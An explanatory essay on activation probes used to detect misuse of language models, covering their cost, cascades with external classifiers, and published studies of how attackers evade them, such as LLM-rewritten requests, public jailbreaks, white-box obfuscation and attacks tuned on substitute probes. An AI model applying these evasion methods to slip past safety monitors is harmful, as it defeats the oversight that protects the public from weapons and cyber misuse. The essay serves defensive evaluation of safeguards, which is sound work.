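# Are cheap activation probes still worth using against AI misuse when attackers can evade them?

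## Activation probes and the dispute about them

An activation probe is a very small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to score some property of the text, such as how likely it is that a user wants help with a cyberattack. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in 2016 as a diagnostic tool for finding what information is present at each depth of a neural network. AI companies have since used probes to guard against misuse of their models, such as for hacking or building biological weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in its public Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a probe scores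 every exchange between user and model.

Activation probes are attractive because they need less computation than the usual alternative, an external classifier. This is a separate language model that judges whether an exchange is harmful. Anthropic's first published system of this kind increased computation by about 23%, and a monitor as capable as the model it guards could double it. But people who try to evade a probe often succeed, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

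### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called activations, with several thousand numbers per list in a large model. Activations carry information about the token and the text before it, including the topic and, often, whether somebody is asking for something dangerous. Nobody needs to know what each number means, because training the probe finds a useful way to weight them.

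A linear probe is one weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number, the bias, that raises or lowers every score. In an invented example, the activation has only three numbers, $x = (0.8, -1.2, 2.0)$, and the probe has $w = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0)$ and $b = -2.0$. The weighted sum is $1.2 - 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6$. Adding the bias gives 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65.

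To set the weights, developers collect exchanges, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations. They measure the probe's error with cross-entropy, a penalty of $-\ln p$ for a harmful example and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. A score of 0.65 gives a penalty of 0.44 if the label is "harmful" and 1.04 if it is "harmless". An optimiser shifts the weights and the bias slightly to lower the penalty. With the label "harmful" and a step size of 0.1, one shift raises the invented example's score from 0.65 to 0.70. The optimiser repeats this over the whole training set without changing the language model.

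The training sets vary a lot in size. In an earlier Anthropic blog post, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information on biological weapons and half harmless. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe for breaches of written rules from ten pairs of examples. They used no optimiser and set the probe's weights to the difference between the two classes' average activations.

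Training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe scores individual tokens. Suppose two exchanges open with the same paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Plain cross-entropy pushes the score for that shared paragraph towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's penalty by how harmful the probe currently rates it, so the harmless opening hardly counts and a confident false alarm counts heavily. They also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, to keep one odd token from causing a whole exchange to be flagged.

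### From scores to a verdict

To judge an exchange, the operator pools the token scores into one score and compares it with a threshold. The pooling method can affect whether the exchange is flagged. Suppose six tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.6. Their mean is 0.37, so the exchange passes. In a text of a thousand tokens, the two high scores would barely change the mean. The operator could instead use the peak of a moving average that starts at zero and at each token takes half the new score plus half the previous average. Here the peak is 0.69, so the exchange is flagged. If only one token had scored 0.9, the peak would have been 0.49 and the exchange would have passed.

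A detector can go wrong in two ways. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, and the miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful exchanges that it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second, so a miss rate means little unless the false-positive rate stands next to it. Kramár and colleagues tested both on probes for cyber misuse, and their results for very long prompts show how strongly pooling affects them:

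| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Non-linear, peak over windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

Kramár and colleagues trained all three probes on short prompts only. The first is nearly useless on long attacks, and the second would flag more than one in eight long ordinary prompts. They selected the third for their further experiments. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is not a linear probe, though it is still tiny.

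Low false-positive rates matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a probe with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10% will catch 90 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so roughly eleven in twelve flags will be mistakes. Developers account for this when they set thresholds. The Gemini researchers, for example, used a formula that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A different weighting would have given different miss rates for the same probes.

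### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A probe only has to compute a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces as it reads the request and writes the reply. An external classifier has to run every token through a second network.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the compute a probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A linear probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it takes $2Ld$ operations per token, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ the width of each. With $L = 46$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 377,000 operations. Gemma 3 4B, standing in for a small external classifier, needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

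However, the inputs to the first figure are wrong. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) prints Google's architecture for the 27B model, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. Within its language model, 4,096 appears only as the size of an intermediate step in the attention mechanism. A configuration file that a user posted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also gives 62 and 5,376. The 46 layers may come from the previous generation, since a configuration of Gemma 2 27B on Hugging Face lists 46 layers and a width of 4,608.

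With the right numbers, the probe takes about 667,000 operations per token and the ratio falls to about 12,000. It falls a little further without the small model's embedding parameters, which serve mainly as a lookup table. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 3.2 billion parameters without them, which means 6.4 billion operations per token and a ratio near 9,600. The published figure is therefore about twice too high, but the conclusion holds because the small classifier still needs roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the probe. By the same count, the probe adds about 0.001% to the work of running the 27B model, while the small classifier adds 12.5%. Kramár and colleagues, working with Gemini, likewise report that language-model classifiers need more than 10,000 times as much computation as their probes.

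Building a probe adds to these running costs. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit into the chips' memory. Someone also has to retrain the probe whenever the developer replaces the model, because the activations change.

### What a flag sets off

A probe flags an exchange when its score exceeds a threshold, and the operator decides what happens next. The harshest response is to refuse, either by blocking the request or by cutting off the reply. The operator can instead send the exchange to a second check that uses more compute, an arrangement known as a cascade. Other options are to hand the request to a weaker model that knows less about dangerous subjects, to log it so that patterns across many requests become visible, or to queue the exchange for human review.

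The harm from a false positive depends on what the operator does when a probe flags an exchange. An operator can set a much lower threshold for logging an exchange than for refusing it, because a mistaken log entry does almost no harm, while a mistaken refusal denies a customer an answer. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%.

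### Attackers and what they can see

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful for a long project than one that works only once. Developers look for both by red-teaming, which means authorising people to attack the system so that they can measure and fix its weaknesses. Anthropic's red-teamers, for example, received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and bounties of up to $35,000. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

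An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence, so testing against one is more demanding than replaying a fixed collection of old attacks, as many tests do. In the post on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues point out that the attacks in their test set came from red-teamers who had targeted other models and knew nothing of the probes. A good score on such a collection shows that a probe recognises attacks it was not trained on, but not how well it performs against someone trying to evade it.

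Attackers also differ in how much access they have. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internals, and in the worst case the probe's weights too, and can work out privately how any text would score. A black-box attacker can only send requests and read the replies. An attacker using a commercial chatbot normally has only black-box access, but can still adapt because they can learn something about the defence from refusals. White-box evasion results therefore don't apply directly to commercial services, and a failure to evade a probe under black-box conditions is weak evidence that it would protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

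### The two positions

Supporters argue that probes should be judged against what operators would do without them, not against a perfect filter. Checking every exchange with a strong classifier is expensive enough that operators may settle for a weaker one or leave some products unguarded, whereas a probe can check everything with very little extra computation. On this view, most misuse comes from people who ask plainly or reuse someone else's jailbreak, and probes handle such requests well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed collection of red-teaming exchanges got past an all-layer probe, nearly as good a result as that of a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a full language model. The probe and the external classifier also made different errors, so they did better together than either did alone. The computation saved by using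 a probe can go to a stronger second check. Anthropic's complete system, with a probe in front, needed 3.5% of the computation of its predecessor, and about 1,700 hours of red-teaming found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. An expert may still evade the probe, but adding one cannot make the expert's task easier if the operator keeps every other safeguard in place. The probe also filters out a large volume of cruder misuse, which leaves reviewers more time for difficult cases.

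Critics of probes argue that safeguards against weapons and serious cyberattacks exist to stop a few capable, patient people, and that those people adapt. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks; their selected probe missed 42% of the cyber requests that another language model had disguised. Adding a probe can also weaken the other safeguards. Operators save money by not running a stronger classifier on requests the probe passes, so an attacker who fools the probe avoids that classifier too, and the system can end up weaker than the classifier alone. Anthropic's red-teaming results are for its whole system and do not show how much the probe contributed. High test scores may also mislead. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) took probes that separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on broad test data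 and tried them on pairs of requests about the same topic. At their original thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, so they were largely detecting the topic. Those requests did not come from adaptive attackers, who would have every reason to exploit such a weakness. Finally, by stopping clumsy attempts, a probe reduces the number of visible incidents and can make its owner overconfident. The owner may then release a more capable model or cancel a more expensive check, and so accept more risk than if there had been no probe.

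## What it shows that a probe can be evaded

"Probes can be evaded" can mean three things. The weakest reading is that evasion is possible, meaning that there is at least one harmful request that the guarded model answers and the probe scores below its threshold. A stronger reading is that evasion is frequent, so that a large share of some class of attempts gets through. The third reading, which is the important one for an operator, is that the people who would misuse a deployed model have the access and skill to evade its probe.

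The mere possibility of evasion is a very weak finding, because any detector that sometimes misses can be evaded, including a human reviewer. Someone who tries a million prompts and gets one past a probe has shown that evasion is possible but rare. Even an attack that works nine times in ten is useless to someone who only has a chat window if it requires the model's weights.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, first circulated in 2024, that probes and other detectors that read a model's activations are not robust to white-box attacks. These attacks could cut the share of harmful requests a probe caught from 100% to 0%. Evasion is therefore possible, and it can be frequent when the attacker has the model's weights. But white-box attacks do not always succeed so completely. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026)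 covers the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document or web page to try to take over the model. There, a white-box attack on a single-layer probe lowered the share it caught from 100% to 47.5%, at a 5% false-positive rate.

Some methods need less access. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), an off-the-shelf language model writes candidate inputs, and the tester sees only how the probe classifies them. This method found recognisable blind spots in a probe for high-stakes conversations. Most attackers have even less access, since commercial services do not normally show users the probe's decisions.

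### The Gemini study

The most useful public evidence on frequency comes from Kramár and colleagues, who gave the same test prompts to thirteen cyber-misuse probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and to three prompted language models. They trained the probes on only 3,175 examples.

The test data included five sets of attacks. The first was short, plain requests that security experts wrote and labelled. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote these requests to make their purpose less obvious, and for the third, the researchers applied public jailbreaks to the original requests. The fourth was conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and the fifth was very long prompts with a harmful request somewhere in a large amount of code. The harmless test data were short and long ordinary coding requests, and security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, asked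 singly and in conversations.

To rank the detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined all these error rates into one number, with the weights they also used to set the probes' thresholds: 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. Their published totals fit this formula:

$$E = \frac{50\,F_o + 2\,F_s + 5\,M}{57}$$

Here $F_o$ is the average false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, $F_s$ is the average false-positive rate on harmless security questions and conversations, and $M$ is the average miss rate over the five attack sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash these averages are 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%, which gives $(25 + 33.8 + 57.5)/57$, or about 2.04%. The prompted models output a label directly and have no threshold to set.

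| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Public jailbreaks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe (peak over windows of ten tokens) | 8.6% | 42.5% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Variant of the selected probe (peak over single tokens) | 8.1% | 23.0% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 2.50% |
| Attention probe, peak over single tokens | 8.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 21.93% |
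| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 47.6% | 70.5% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 41.8% | 10.6% | 55.4% | 25.5% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 20.7% | 8.7% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 33.9% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 6.7% | 2.21% |

The weighted error in the last column is nearly useless for judging evasion. Rewritten attacks are one of five attack sets, so they carry one fifty-seventh of the total weight. The selected probe misses 42.5% of them, which adds about 0.7 points to its score of 2.64%. If it had missed all of them, its score would have been about 3.65%, still slightly better than Flash Lite's. Kramár and colleagues' finding that their best probes perform comparably to language models therefore mostly reflects how rarely both flag ordinary traffic.

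The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks. But it was hard to evade at least partly because it flagged so much text, including 44% of long ordinary prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations.

### What the 42% measures

The 42% miss rate overstates the effect of rewriting, because the selected probe also missed 8.6% of the plain requests. The published percentages are consistent with 431 requests in each form, which would mean the probe missed about 37 plain requests and 183 rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore added about 34 percentage points to the probe's miss rate, compared with 12 for Flash, 15 for the variant in the table's second row and 18 for Pro.

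The figure also depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weight of 1 on a missed attack instead of 5. The selected probe then flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts, down from 0.7%, but its miss rate on rewritten attacks rose to 70%. An operator who cares more about false alarms than Google DeepMind did would get a probe that is much easier to evade, even with the same design and training data.

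The rewriting required no access to weights or to the probe's score. A commercially available model rewrote each request once. Kramár and colleagues had first built a more elaborate attack, in which a model got up to ten turns and was told after each one whether it had evaded the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. This did no better than repeating the first turn independently. They also tuned the rewriting instructions automatically, which raised the share of single attempts that both evaded the monitor and got a harmful answer from 20% to 26%. An outsider could not easily copy that tuning but would not lose much without it.

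A kind of evasion that needs no special access worked against the selected probe roughly two times in five, so this evidence shows much more than that evasion is possible. But that rate doesn't measure how often attackers would get what they want, because they also need the model to answer usefully and any other safeguard to miss the exchange.

Public jailbreaks are even easier for an attacker to use, since they only have to be copied. How well a probe catches them depends almost entirely on its design. The averaged linear probe missed 70% of these prompts and the selected probe missed 2.4%, although both read activations from the same model and neither was trained on jailbreaks. *Before the Last Token* (2026) describes another weak design, a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt. Such probes caught most plain harmful requests but missed many of the same requests inside known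 jailbreak templates. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the probes already flagged a fair number of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Showing that public jailbreaks defeat one of these simple probes is therefore weak evidence against probes in general.

The study has several limits. It covers only cyber misuse, which is hard for any detector because defenders and attackers ask similar questions, so the rates may differ for biological weapons. The detectors processed only users' messages, not the model's replies. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some apparent errors are labeling mistakes. And a language model wrote the disguised requests, so the results don't show what a skilled person would achieve with a few weeks of work.

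### Failing without an attacker

A probe can also miss harmful content because the input is unlike its training data, even when nobody is trying to fool it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) treats this failure separately from attacks and argues that developers should test for both before deployment. The two are easy to confuse because either can produce a very high miss rate.

The averaged linear probe's 99% miss rate on long attacks is the clearest example. Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens, of which ten are harmful and score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1. The mean score is

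$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + (n - 10) \times 0.1}{n} = 0.1 + \frac{8}{n}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the probe flags this prompt only if it has fewer than 16 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, about the size of the long prompts in the Gemini study, the probe still gives the harmful passage a high score, but the mean over the whole prompt is 0.10001, and no usable threshold could tell the prompt apart from a harmless one.

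The fix is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the window that covers the harmful passage scores 0.9 however long the rest of the prompt is. A single stray token that scores 0.9 among harmless neighbours does not trigger a flag, because its window averages only 0.18. The selected probe works this way, but also learns how much weight to give each token within a window.

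Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because each additional window is another chance for one. If a prompt contains 900,000 windows and the operator wants to flag no more than 1% of such prompts by mistake, the false-alarm rate per window has to be about one in 90 million. This assumes the windows are independent, but real ones overlap, which loosens the requirement somewhat. This is why the attention probe, which takes its peaks over single tokens, flagged so many long ordinary prompts.

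*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in chemistry and biology, where a few technical terms in a legitimate discussion can push a probe over its threshold. Its method averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of taking the top one. In an invented case, a harmless text with one window at 0.9 and the next seven at 0.2 would average 0.29, while a harmful text with eight windows at 0.7 would average 0.7. Together with a training penalty on uneven scores in harmless exchanges, this averaging raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36% over earlier probes of this kind.

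Other failures of this sort are harder to repair because they concern what the probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues concluded from controlled experiments that probes for malicious input learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness, which would explain why they do badly on unfamiliar data. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing telltale words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. A probe with no information would get 0.5, so an AUROC below 0.10 means the probe ranked most pairs the wrong way round. This suggests that removing the words did more than take away a clue, so the result is hard to interpret as a measure of how much probes rely on vocabulary.

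*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) supports a more moderate conclusion. Its probes clearly outperformed a method that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Thresholds set on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that even an ordinary typo causes a large shift in the activations at the mistyped token. The shift fades quickly over the tokens that follow, so a probe that reads a single position is exposed to it.

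An attacker who learns of any of these failures can exploit it, but developers can fix many of them because unfamiliar input does not change in response to the fix. The Gemini results support this. The selected probe fixed nearly all of the averaged linear probe's misses on long attacks, but misses on rewritten attacks fell only from 48% to 42%, which is consistent with the researchers' concession about adaptive attacks.

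### Whether language models are harder to fool

The Gemini table only partly supports the view that this weakness is peculiar to probes. Critics might hold that view because a simple weighted sum should be easier to fool than a language model that reads the whole text. Flash missed half as many rewritten attacks as the selected probe, but Pro missed 34% and Flash Lite 42%, both within sampling error of the probe's rate. On public jailbreaks, the selected probe did better than all three language models.

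Part of Flash's advantage also comes from flagging more. It flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, while the selected probe flagged 6.7%. The variant in the table's second row is a fairer comparison because it flagged 12.8%. It missed about 99 of the 431 rewritten attacks and Flash missed 89, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the variant flagged more long ordinary prompts than Flash (1.9% against 0.7%), and its results varied much more between training runs, which is why Kramár and colleagues did not choose it. A developer who retrained it might get a worse probe.

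*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compares an activation probe on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with two guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It sets every detector to a false-positive rate of 1% and measures the share of harmful responses each one missed. Across four families of attack that did not try to evade the detector, the probe missed between 33% and 86%, Qwen3Guard between 39% and 88%, and Llama Guard between 64% and 90%. The probe missed less than both guards on two of the four.

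They then adapted the strongest of these attacks, an automated search, to each detector. The attacker could not query the deployed detector but could practise on a substitute. For the probe, this was another probe trained for the same job, and for both guards it was a smaller Qwen model. The probe missed 93% of the adapted attacks, Llama Guard 85% and Qwen3Guard 79%, but the uneven substitutes make the probe look weaker by comparison. The smaller Qwen model was a poor substitute, since adapting the attack with it lowered Llama Guard's miss rate from 90% and Qwen3Guard's from 88%. If a sensible attacker used whichever version worked better against each detector, all three would miss between 88% and 93%.

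The best evidence for the critics is *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which tested attacks against seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. A linear probe on a middle layer separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts produced by an attacker with knowledge of the probe. Under the same kind of attack, a guard model with 8 billion parameters cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. When the attacker instead used a language model that rewrote its own prompts, the attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time.

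This is a large difference, though it may overstate the gap between the two kinds of detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not have enough compute to adapt the attack to one of their seven safeguards. They list the probes, but not the guard model, among those that need little enough compute to check at every step of the search. Needing so little compute may therefore be a weakness in a probe, but only against an attacker who has a copy and can test candidate prompts on it.

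In the prompt-injection study, the attack that halved the probe's catch rate barely affected a separate text classifier, whose catch rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. Because the attack targeted only the probe, this shows that fooling one detector doesn't necessarily fool another, but not that the text classifier would have withstood an attack designed for it.

These studies suggest that a simple linear probe is particularly easy to evade for an attacker who can compute its score. They do not support the idea that only probes can be evaded.

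### Defences tested during 2026

Several groups have tried to make probes harder to evade, and their results vary a great deal between models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that checks the first few tokens of a reply and stops the model if they look like compliance with a harmful request. On a Llama model, it caught 65% of inputs that a search had selected for their low probe scores, and 30% of such attacks still succeeded. On a Mistral model, a probe built the same way caught none of the attacks adapted to evade it. The Llama probe also stopped every example of another kind of attack, but this isn't evidence that it can detect them, because it stopped every harmless reply in that test too.

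Combining probes from several layers may make evasion harder. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* presents a detector that does this with fewer than five million parameters. Its accuracy stayed above 94% under attacks that lowered other methods' accuracy by 32%. This result cannot be compared directly with the miss rates in the Gemini study, because accuracy reflects both misses and false alarms.

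He and colleagues tested a different threat, in which someone fine-tunes a model to converse in a cipher so that a text filter receives only scrambled characters. Probes trained on the original model still separated harmful from harmless exchanges with an AUROC of over 98.85%. To answer in cipher, the model has to work out what the request means, and its activations evidently still reflect that meaning. This gives probes an advantage over text filters when attackers disguise their wording, but it would not necessarily help against an attack that searches for activations the probe scores as harmless.

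The watermarking method of Aremu and colleagues is the most direct attempt to deal with adaptive attackers. An attacker can practise on a substitute probe because any two probes trained for the same task on the same model detect much the same pattern. Aremu and colleagues instead choose a secret random direction in activation space and fine-tune the guarded model so that its activations point that way whenever it produces harmful content. The detector only has to measure how closely the activations align with that direction. An attacker who practises on a different direction learns little about the secret one.

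Attacks adapted to a substitute evaded this detector 37% of the time, compared with 93% for an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. Practising on four substitutes at once did not help the attacker. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 got past all four, and six of those also got past a fifth detector that the attacker had not seen. The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on standard tests by up to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in coding.

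The improvement is smaller than it looks from these numbers. The same automated search evaded the watermark detector 68% of the time when it ignored the detector, so an attacker would do better not to adapt. If the attacker uses the better version of the search in each case, the secret direction reduces evasion from 93% to 68%. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed detector or have white-box access to it.

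## The probe as the first stage of a cascade

A probe used alone has to balance missed attacks against mistaken refusals with a single threshold. A cascade eases this tradeoff because a high probe score sends the exchange to a stronger classifier instead of directly triggering a refusal.

While the guarded model reads a request and writes its reply, the probe scores each token. If the running score stays below the escalation threshold, the user receives the reply without further checks. If the score crosses the threshold, the system sends the exchange so far to an external classifier, which scores the text. The system refuses only if the classifier's score, or a combination of both scores, is high enough.

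In a cascade, a false alarm from the probe uses some computation and perhaps causes a short delay, so the operator can tolerate many of them. Suppose an operator handles a million harmless exchanges and will accept 500 mistaken refusals. A probe acting alone would need a false-positive rate of at most 0.05%. With a classifier behind it, the probe can flag 5% of the exchanges, or 50,000, as long as the classifier clears 99% of those. The probe can therefore use a lower threshold and flag more attacks.

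In the post on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

Here $C_1$ is the computation the first stage uses, $C_2$ is the computation the second stage uses, and $f$ is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. The formula leaves out harmful exchanges because they make up so little of real traffic. The post's illustrative figures are 0.1% of the guarded model's computation for a probe and 25% for a large external classifier. Escalating 5% of traffic would then use 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. If the first stage were a small language model using 2%, the total would be 3.25%, most of it for screening harmless traffic.

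### How the design developed

Kramár and colleagues trace the idea of a cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Its first layer used little compute to reject most of the candidates and left the doubtful ones for layers that used more.

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tested different first stages in front of a fixed second stage, a classifier as large as the guarded model. The best were a probe that takes the peak of a moving average and a copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained. Either one cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The probe was the better choice when the compute budget was below 5% of what the large classifier uses.

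Some of these cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though adding a weaker model in front can only remove flags. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two models make different mistakes. With a low escalation threshold, the probe clears many harmless exchanges that the large classifier would have flagged by mistake, and very few harmful ones. They warned that this gain might disappear if attackers could easily find requests that score low on the probe. They also suggested including the probe's score in the final decision and letting the probe alone decide cases that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Anthropic later adopted the first suggestion, and Google DeepMind tested the second.

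McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a similar arrangement on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Their probes looked for conversations with serious real-world consequences, such as medical emergencies, so misuse was only part of the target. The best probe caught 43% of these conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be the only monitor if false positives directly affect users. The probes caught many more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which an operator can accept when a flag only triggers further analysis.

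Their cascade sent the most uncertain cases to a language model and averaged the two scores. It often matched a language model working alone while using a third to a half of the compute. Even a monitor worse than the probe improved the result when combined with it, which again suggests that the two make different errors. But the cascade did not beat their strongest monitor, a prompted copy of the 70-billion-parameter model.

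Their rule for choosing uncertain cases would not work well for rare misuse. It selects the exchanges whose probe scores are closest to the median. The test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two. If one exchange in ten thousand is harmful, the median exchange is an ordinary one, so the rule would send ordinary exchanges to the expensive monitor and skip those with the highest scores.

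### Anthropic's production design

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Some attacks got past them because the reply looked harmless on its own, so Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request and repeats the check as the model writes. This change increased the compute used by the safeguards by half.

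To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two external classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The production design described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe. The team tested this design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real queries without acting on the results.

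| Safeguard | How it screens traffic | Computation, relative to the earlier safeguards | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier safeguards | Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Fine-tuned Haiku 3.5 on everything | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | Small classifier on everything, fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on about 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
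| Production design | Probe on everything, fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on about 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production design needs about one fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, and the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. Moving to the newer Haiku classifier, with more efficient software around it, had already cut computation by a factor of three. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from running that classifier on only a small share of traffic.

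The probe saved so much because screening made up 77% of the cascade's cost. If the Haiku classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cost formula gives a total of 0.433 for the cascade without a probe, with 1/3 for screening and 0.1 for escalations. With the probe, screening costs almost nothing, and the lower escalation rate reduces the cost of escalations to 0.055. The total is then about an eighth of what it was, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the earlier safeguards added 23% to the cost of running the model, as Anthropic's first published version did, the production design would add about 0.8%.

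The refusal rates are less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production design's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first published version, but their own later implementation of that first design refused only 0.073%. The single exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe both refused fewer queries than the production design. The cascade without a probe would refuse about 360 queries per million, compared with about 500 for the production design. These figures come from different periods and partly from different guarded models, so the gap may not be due to the probe. They do show that the probe's main benefit was reduced computation, and that the refusal rate did not fall as well.

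Out of a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000, and the second stage would clear more than 99% of them. It does this with a combined score:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, the input to the sigmoid function, so a positive value means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives an escalated exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −5. The combined score is 1.10 − 2.25 = −1.15, which is a probability of about 24%. If the operator refuses at 50%, this exchange passes. With a classifier logit of −0.5, the combined score would be 0.875 and the system would refuse, even though the classifier alone would let the exchange through.

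### Training a probe to follow a reply

A probe in this position has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. Cunningham and colleagues' two changes to training, smoothing over 16 tokens and weighting each token's penalty, serve this purpose. With $\bar{z}_t$ as the smoothed logit at token $t$, the weight is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

This formula is the softmax function. Its denominator sums over all scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more weight higher scores get, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

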